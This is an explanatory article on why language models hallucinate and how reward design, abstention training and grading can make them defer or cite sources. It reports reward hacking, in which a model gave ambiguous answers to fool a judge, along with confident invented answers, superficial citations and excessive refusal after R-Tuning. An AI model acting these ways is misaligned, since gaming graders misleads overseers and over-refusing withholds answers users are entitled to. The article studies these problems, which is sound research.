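# Training language models to defer and cite sources when evidence is weak

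## Why ordinary training rewards guessing, and what is rewarded instead

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which are usually called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and DeepSeek a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said it did not know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

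The ordinary way of scoring answers favours guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so an abstention (a response such as "I don't know") earns the same as a false answer. Developers can instead reward a model for admitting ignorance, stating how sure it is, passing the question on, or pointing to a source that the reader can check.

| Chance that the best guess is right | Expected score for guessing | Score for abstaining |
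|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 in 365 (a stranger's birthday) | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Guessing scores higher than abstaining in every row except the last, where they tie. Kalai and colleagues prove the general case. Suppose the question has a correct answer on a finite list of plausible ones. The probabilities the model assigns to the answers on the list must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof holds whatever the model believes, which is why the article calls guessing a dominant strategy.

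OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for a general audience, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that evaluations influence models through developers, who use scores to choose between models, data and methods. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench's ten-point scale, "I don't know" would probably earn a 3 or 4, while a "fair" response containing hallucinations earns a 5 or 6.

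The same researchers measured what a developer gives up by making a model more careful. They had each of four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice, then asked the model whether its two answers agreed, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if they did not. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would surely accept that trade, but the careful version scores seven points lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues would rather state the penalty for errors in the question itself, a format they call an open rubric.

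### Where the false answers come from

Scoring explains why a model guesses when it could abstain, but its guesses are so often false because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a huge body of text by predicting each next word. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. The model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier mislabels statements. The classifier does well on spelling, which follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will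 be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between one-off facts and hallucination on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows hallucination to rise more slowly than the share of one-off facts, because the exact bound subtracts a term for the mismatch between the model's probabilities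 and the true frequencies, and this mismatch grew with the share of one-off facts in these experiments. Miao and Kearns also found that language models they fine-tuned on short biographies hallucinated more when more of the facts were one-off.

The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. A finished model can avoid it by abstaining, but asking it to abstain may not be enough. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

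### How a reward changes a model

After pretraining, developers adjust the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a grader scores it with a number called the reward, and an algorithm alters the model to make high-reward responses more likely. In this setting, researchers call the model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt.

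The grader can be a second model trained on human preferences. People often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the grader learns this bias, so a plausible invention scores higher than an admission of ignorance. The grader can also be a program that checks the final answer against a reference, which doesn't have this bias. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of a family of open models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its reward was 10 for a response that the program could verify as correct and 0 for any other, over about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction-following. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, so training rewards guessing in the same way as the scoring in the table above, whether a correct answer earns 10 points or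 1.

Reward alone would let the policy move anywhere that the score is high, including into strange text that happens to satisfy the grader. Most recipes therefore charge for movement. In RLVR as *Tulu 3* defines it, the policy maximises

reward − β × KL

where KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price. KL is zero as long as the two models agree. The team behind *Tulu 3* tried values of β from 0.1 down to 0.001, and found that a lower price let the model drift further and typically brought down its average score across a broad set of tests. Not everyone keeps the term: *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) drops it to leave the model freer to explore. For a developer who wants more abstention the penalty is a mixed blessing.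 It guards against a slide into odd behaviour, but if the starting model hardly ever says "I don't know", learning to say it often is itself a large and costly movement.

The algorithm in much of this work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same question, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, and compares each with the rest of its group. Every response receives an advantage:

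A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward of the response, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If four responses to the PGGB question are the right expansion, two invented ones and an "I don't know", accuracy scoring gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by the number of responses, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does). The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The right-hand columns of the table repeat the calculation with a reward of −1 for a false answer, which gives a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.829.

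| Response | Reward for accuracy only | Advantage | Reward with −1 for a false answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Guild of Great Britain | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| First invented expansion | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Second invented expansion | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

When training scores only accuracy, it discourages abstaining as much as inventing an answer. If wrong answers are also penalized, training reinforces abstaining, though less than answering correctly.

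The penalty teaches the model nothing when all four responses to a question are invented, because they all earn the same reward and none differs from the mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a group with nearly uniform rewards contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its responses were wrong. GRPO therefore cannot reinforce abstention in a model that never abstains, however large the reward for abstaining.

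### Four signals a reward can act on

The simplest way for a model to signal doubt is to abstain. It could also state a confidence, as in "Production Guild of Great Britain, 40% sure", and a grader could compare its stated confidence with its accuracy over many questions. It could ask the user where the abbreviation appeared, or hand the query to a search tool, a stronger model or a person, and the value of doing so would depend on what comes back. Or it could cite a source for its answer, such as the guild's own website, and the grader could check whether the page supports the answer. Deferral includes abstaining, asking and handing over. Active uncertainty elicitation is training that makes a model signal its own uncertainty and rewards it when the signal is accurate.

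In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a wider change that includes this training. Researchers used to measure a model's uncertainty after it had finished a response, to diagnose it. Increasingly, they use the measurement while the model is working, to decide what it does next. Zhang and colleagues rank a good clarifying question above simply abstaining, because abstaining is safe but can leave the user with nothing, while a question can remove the doubt. They add that a model that asks good questions is harder to build.

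A citation gives the reader a source to check, but it does not report how likely the answer is to be right. A stated confidence reports that probability directly, and an abstention or a hand-over implies that it was too low to go ahead. The model could cite the same web page for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and for one with a 95% chance, and the reader would see no difference. A rule that scores probabilities therefore cannot grade a citation, so a person or program has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

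The grader also cannot assume that the cited source exists. References have been a prominent source of hallucinations, which the theory of one-off facts does not easily explain, because the same titles appear many times across authors' web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the hallucinations occur because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

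### Coverage and calibration on 100 questions

Two measurements describe how a model handles its uncertainty: coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and the share of those answers that are correct. Figures that OpenAI published for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show why both are needed. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini abstained on 1, answered 24 correctly and got 75 wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52, answered 22 correctly and got 26 wrong. Coverage was therefore 99% for o4-mini, with 24% of its answers correct, and 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 46% correct. By plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it gave 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

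Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Suppose that gpt-5-thinking-mini had put a confidence of 75% on 20 of its 48 answers and 25% on the other 28. It would be calibrated if 15 of the 20 and 7 of the 28 were correct, which would account for its 22 correct answers. A model that put 46% on all 48 answers would also be calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help the reader tell correct answers from wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, an imaginary model that answers every question wrongly, states 0% confidence each time, and has no calibration error.

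In the same example, if the model abstained on its 28 doubtful answers, wrong answers would fall from 26 to 5, but the user would also lose 7 correct answers and coverage would fall to 20%. With one point off for each wrong answer, the total would still rise from −4 to 10. If the model also abstained on the remaining 20, it would make no errors but answer nothing. Deferring on questions that the model would have answered correctly is excessive deferral, and training can push this until the model refuses everything.

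Current leaderboards show how little can be learned from a single number. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. About 12% of its answers are therefore wrong, so it gives a false answer to more than half of the questions it does not answer correctly. This proportion is the benchmark's hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and the tiny LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. A small model can answer few questions correctly and still have a low rate if it abstains on most of the others. Abstention can also rise or fall between versions of a model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

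Rewarding models for citing sources risks superficial citation. If a model is rewarded for including a source, it can learn to add one even when the source doesn't support the claim or the model didn't use it. For example, adding a link to the false answer "Perfect Guard Group Buy" would make it look better supported without making it true.

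## Choosing the training questions and the grader

Before rewarding a model for abstaining, a developer needs questions the model should abstain from and a grader that can recognise an abstention. Some questions suit every model because nobody can answer them. Others suit only some models, since one model may have memorised a person's birthday that another has not.

### Finding what a model does not know

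The usual way to find questions a model can't answer is to ask it each question many times. A language model picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so its answers vary. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as unknown to the model if none of them was correct.

The chance of getting at least one correct response depends heavily on the number of responses. If each response has a probability p of being correct, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k for k responses.

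| Chance that a single response is correct | Marked as known after 1 response | After 8 responses | After 256 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 92% |
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.3% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |

With 256 responses, a model that picked dates at random would count as knowing half of all birthdays. Wei and colleagues sampled less randomly than the model's own probabilities would dictate, which makes lucky correct answers rarer but does not eliminate them. Pass@k is the share of questions with at least one correct response in k tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves that it is a weighted average, over all thresholds τ, of the share of questions whose success rate is at least τ, with weights of k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For 256 responses, the average threshold under these weights is 1/257,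 or about 0.4%, and hardly any user would want an answer with so small a chance of being right.

A developer can avoid mistaking most lucky guesses for knowledge by counting how many responses to a question are correct, instead of looking for a single correct one. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) drew ten responses to each open-ended question, recorded the share that were correct, and measured how similar the ten were to each other. A model that is right three times out of ten and gives seven unrelated wrong answers is probably guessing.

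Sampling can also miss knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, drawing 1,000 answers to each. It also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. A developer who probed by sampling would label these questions unknown. That label describes what the model can say rather than everything it has stored, but it is reasonable for now because a model that never produces the right answer can only abstain or say something false.

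The labels also go out of date, because training changes the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on a multiple-choice exam. Its accuracy rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below one half. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles that required it to show that a statement did not follow from some facts and rules. The share of its attempts that passed an automatic check rose from 66% to 77%.

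When Wei and colleagues added their 256-response labels to a reward that already distinguished abstentions from errors, the average score over four tests (correct answers minus false ones) fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates knowledge during training, from the responses that GRPO samples anyway, and treats a question as known if any response in the current group is correct. With groups of four, the method often misclassified known questions as unknown, and the trained model answered only 32% of the test questions correctly, compared with 43% for groups of eight. Groups of sixteen brought no further gain.

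The questions also need to be hard enough. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on questions it initially got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of test questions and answered 51% incorrectly. When they trained it on questions it initially got right about 10% of the time, it abstained on 39% and answered 18% incorrectly.

### Three reasons to defer

A model should defer if nobody knows the answer, if it does not know the answer itself, or if the user has left out something it needs. Each case requires a different response and different training data.

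Questions that nobody can answer are the easiest to collect, because the same label is correct for every model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates questions with no agreed answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, from questions that rest on a false premise. "I don't know" is a fair response to a request for a forecast that no one can make, but a user who asks about an event that never happened should be told so. Wei and colleagues therefore instructed their models to reply "invalid question" to a false premise and "I don't know" only when uncertain.

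The developer has to test each model separately to find gaps in its own knowledge, because labels made for one model may teach another to refuse questions it can answer.

Missing context differs from the other cases because the user can often supply it. Suppose someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. A model can work out the erased number if the problem says the list starts at 1, but not if the problem leaves out the starting point. A model that then says "I don't know" is right, but it would help more by asking where the list starts. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) builds this preference into the reward. It ranks asking for the missing premise highest, followed by a conditional answer ("if the list starts at 1, then..."), and then abstention. It penalizes unsupported assumptions.

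*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a simpler scheme. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. The grader needs a reference statement of the missing information for every question. That statement is easy to write if the developer made the question by deleting information from a complete one, but much harder for a real user's question, such as the one about PGGB, where the missing context could be almost anything.

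### Supervised training on "I don't know"

The older way to use such labels is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example responses. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In another version, "I don't know" replaces the answer.

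A variant of the method finds uncertain questions without reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question from the model and computes their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the ten that give each answer. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, an even split between two has 0.69, and ten different answers have 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the "unsure" label. The variant usually ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than the original method did, although a model that repeats the same mistake ten times will count as certain.

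In the first tests, on three collections of unanswerable questions, models trained with R-Tuning refused 87% to 99% of the questions, compared with 1% to 35% for models given ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that refuses everything would also score high on these tests. Later comparisons, which used the version of R-Tuning with "I don't know" as the answer, found that the models refused far too often. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on general-knowledge questions and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

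| Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, told that it may abstain | 81.7% | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| After R-Tuning | 10.3% | 87.8% | 1.9% |

Almost all the errors disappeared, but so did most of the correct answers. The model must have abstained on at least 85% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, even if every question it still answered was one of them. Wei and colleagues saw the same thing on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Their R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before training.

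The overshoot depends on the setting. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 45% of ARC-Challenge after the same training, about half as often as Llama. When Wei and colleagues gave their R-Tuned Llama model retrieved documents, it abstained on only about 11% of questions on average and answered slightly more of them correctly than the untrained model.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the excessive refusals to contradictory labels. The model can represent two questions almost identically, but one is labelled with its answer and the other with "I don't know" because the model got the first right and the second wrong. The model then learns to refuse both. Fine-tuning also creates conflicts by enabling the model to answer questions that are still labelled "I don't know". To reduce these conflicts, they first run a short trial of the training and drop any "I don't know" question on which accuracy rises. From the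 remaining "I don't know" questions, they keep those on which the model is least certain.

Changing a few labels can change a model's behaviour. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2.5% of the responses in the fine-tuning data of four small models as abstentions, and all four then abstained more often on questions with no known answer. Choosing the examples by their estimated influence on abstention had a larger effect than choosing them at random. Rewriting the examples also worked better than deleting them or counting them twice, which had weak and inconsistent effects.

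### What reinforcement learning does to refusals

Reinforcement learning does not need a scripted "I don't know", but rewarding only accuracy will remove the refusals a model already makes. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this loss with competition mathematics problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact, making a condition vague or removing the question. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

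Before reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems written by people. Afterward, it refused 8%. One of the paper's examples is the blackboard problem without its starting number. A model trained for accuracy assumed the board had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The model received a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

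| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning | Accuracy only | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusals of unanswerable questions** | | |
| Word problems written by people | 8% | 85% |
| Spoiled competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| **Accuracy on answerable problems** | | |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 72% | 72% |
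| Minerva (undergraduate) | 23% | 19% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 57% | 50% |

The mix raised the rate well above the original 30%, but accuracy on these tests fell by up to seven points. The right share varies by model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics refused only 4% of the word problems after training on the 10% mix, and needed about a 30% mix before it refused reliably. With a 50% mix, accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B.

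The 99% refusal rate on factual questions cannot rule out excessive deferral. All the answerable problems in the tests were in mathematics or physics, so a model that had learned to refuse any factual question would get the same result. Shi and colleagues take the rate as a sign that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge outside mathematics. The training labels also contain errors. In a manual check of 300 samples, about 87% of o3-mini's changes were valid, which suggests that the reward sometimes penalised a model for solving a problem that still had a solution.

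### Grading the response

The grader has to sort responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In mathematics a program can do this well, because it can compare the final number with the reference and look for a fixed phrase such as "I don't know". Factual answers are harder to grade because the same fact can be worded in many ways. For example, an exact match rejects "NYC" if the reference is "New York City".

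A strict grader makes answering look riskier than it is. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Answering then scores 0.2 on average, which is better than abstaining. If the grader recognises only half of the correct answers, the model appears to be right 30% of the time and answering scores −0.4 on average. Abstaining now scores higher, although the model is as accurate as before. Wei and colleagues saw a similar shift towards abstaining when they replaced their model judge with a rule-based one. The trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right, whereas the version trained with a model judge abstained on 24%.

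A model judge accepts different wordings of an answer, but the model in training can exploit it. Gao and colleagues originally had a judge label each response as correct, wrong or abstaining. The model learned to give ambiguous responses, which the judge labeled correct if they contained the right answer and abstaining if they did not. This let the model guess without risking the penalty for a wrong answer. The researchers now search for phrases such as "I don't know" first, count any response that contains one as an abstention, and send only the rest to the judge.

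This closes the loophole, since a response that both guesses and abstains can no longer earn the reward for a correct answer. Such a response can still mislead the reader. One of their models, asked what would happen after farmers hunted away the local hawks, replied that the chicken population would probably increase but that it didn't know the exact outcome. The correct option was that mice and rats would multiply. The grader counted the response as an abstention, so the wrong prediction went unpenalized. A search for fixed phrases also misses abstentions that are worded differently, such as "there is no reliable record of this".

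The grader needs a separate rule for hedges that commit to one answer. "It is probably the Production Guild of Great Britain" contains an answer, so a grader that ignores the word "probably" gives it full marks, just as it would without the hedge. Wei and colleagues told their judge to give no credit to any response that contradicts itself, such as one that offers two incompatible answers. This stops a model from listing several possibilities and collecting the reward for one of them.

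Checking the final answer cannot show whether the model had good grounds for it. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model found no mention of a win in its documents and concluded that the number was zero. The judge marked the answer correct, because Lizzo has never won it. The same reasoning would have produced a false answer if she had won and the documents had left it out.

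### When people judge the wording

Many questions have no reference answer, so developers grade the responses with a reward model, which learns from human preferences and can pick up people's liking for confident wording. Shi and colleagues suggest that preference data may contain too few refusals or fail to reward them, but they did not test this.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive responses were and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that preference data used to train models was biased against responses that expressed uncertainty.

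Reward models show a similar bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to responses and found that reward models favoured high confidence regardless of response quality. A policy trained on such a reward can raise its score by sounding surer without becoming more accurate.

The effect on false answers is less consistent. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues, training Llama with human-preference methods raised its false answers from 53% to 58% on average and lowered its correct answers from 32% to 21% when it had no documents to consult. With documents, false answers fell from 54% to 50% and correct answers rose from 38% to 43%. The comparison does not separate the effect of confident wording from that of everything else the model learned from the preference data.

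## Setting the price of a wrong answer

Once a grader can distinguish correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, the developer has to choose a reward for each. A common scheme, the ternary reward, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. The penalty λ (lambda) determines how likely an answer must be to be correct before answering earns more, on average, than abstaining.

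### The answer threshold

Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct. If the model answers, it earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − λ(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, which rearranges to

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, in a study of recognition systems that could reject an input rather than risk mislabelling it.

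| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Expected score for answering when 60% sure | Expected score for answering when 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.00 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and abstain when it is 3 or 9. A model that is 90% sure should answer when the penalty is 1 or 3, and at 9 answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

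Some tests reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors. They give 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being correct, answering scores p on average, so it should answer when p is above t. This scheme is equivalent to penalizing errors, because subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. The two schemes are also interchangeable in GRPO, because the rescaling cancels out of the advantage formula.

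Answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being correct exceeds a threshold of (abstention − wrong) / (correct − wrong), so the effect of a penalty depends on what a correct answer earns. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) told models that a correct choice was worth 4 points and a wrong one −0.5, −1 or −2. If abstaining scores 0, those penalties give thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. At −1, guessing blindly among four options, which is right 25% of the time, still scores better on average than abstaining.

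A model trained with GRPO does not have to calculate the threshold. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the model gives eight responses to a question, of which five are correct, two are wrong and one is an abstention. The rewards add up to 5 − 6 = −1, so the group's mean is below zero and the abstention has a positive advantage. Five of the seven answers were right, or 71%, which is below the 75% threshold. With six correct and one wrong, the mean would be above zero and training would discourage the abstention. Small groups make this test noisy. If a model is right 80% of the time, 42% of such groups will still have five or fewer correct answers out of seven and push it towards abstaining, although the other groups push harder the opposite way.

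### Telling the model the penalty

A language model can't adjust to a penalty for wrong answers unless the test states the penalty, as exam boards usually do for students. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which the question includes the scoring rules. For a 75% threshold, the rules instruct the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below 75% and state that an abstention counts as 75% correct.

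They tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested each model with the consistency check described earlier, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives the average score per question at a penalty of 1.

| Average score at a penalty of 1 | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
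|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored higher when they knew the penalty. With one exception, they also abstained more as the threshold rose, but still far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers the model gave were correct.

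Open rubrics also stop caution from lowering a model's leaderboard rank. With no rubric, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of them. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. A developer could therefore release the more careful model without dropping in the ranking. But users seldom state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a good score under an open rubric doesn't show how the model behaves when nobody mentions a penalty.

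### Training at a penalty of 1

Wei and colleagues built the penalty into training instead. Their method, TruthRL, uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%. For comparison, they trained other models with a binary reward that also gives −1 to abstentions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, for which a search tool supplied Wikipedia passages.

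| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with documents | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 50.7% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Ternary training more than halved the number of wrong answers and raised the number of correct ones. Binary training produced the most correct answers but twice as many wrong ones as ternary training, and it nearly eliminated abstentions.

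Whether the ternary model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, it gives 3.7 fewer correct answers than the binary model and 20.1 fewer wrong ones. If λ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one, the two models are equally good when 20.1 × λ = 3.7, or λ ≈ 0.18. Above that, the ternary model is better. Abstaining can also do harm, since the user has to look elsewhere. If that harm is a tenth of the benefit of a correct answer, the break-even λ rises to about 0.30. A programmer who can run suggested code in a second and discard it if it fails might still prefer the binary model, but someone who can't check the answer should prefer the ternary one.

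The models were trained on CRAG, and Llama with documents is the most favourable case. The next table averages the results over all four tests.

| Average over four tests (correct / wrong) | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% | 0.27 |
| Llama, without documents | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% | 0.13 |
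| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% | 0.29 |
| Qwen, without documents | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% | 0.17 |

Wrong answers fell sharply in every row, but correct answers rose only for Llama with documents and fell by one to four points in the other three. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the ternary models gave more wrong answers than correct ones in all four settings, and Llama without documents gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the models would have scored higher on MuSiQue by abstaining on every question.

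The ternary Llama model mostly abstained when it should. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method got right, it abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly, while the binary model answered nearly all wrongly. On questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the drop came from more correct answers.

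### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which put the threshold at 25% and 75%. They found that a reward of 0 worked best, but they measured success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which assumes a penalty of 1. The last three columns below show the same models rescored at the penalty that matches each threshold.

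| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1/3 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

At a penalty of 3, the most cautious model scores highest and is the only one to do better than always abstaining. At a penalty of one third, the model trained with a reward of 0 still scores highest, though narrowly. A reward of 0 is therefore a good default when the penalty for errors is low or moderate, but not when it is high.

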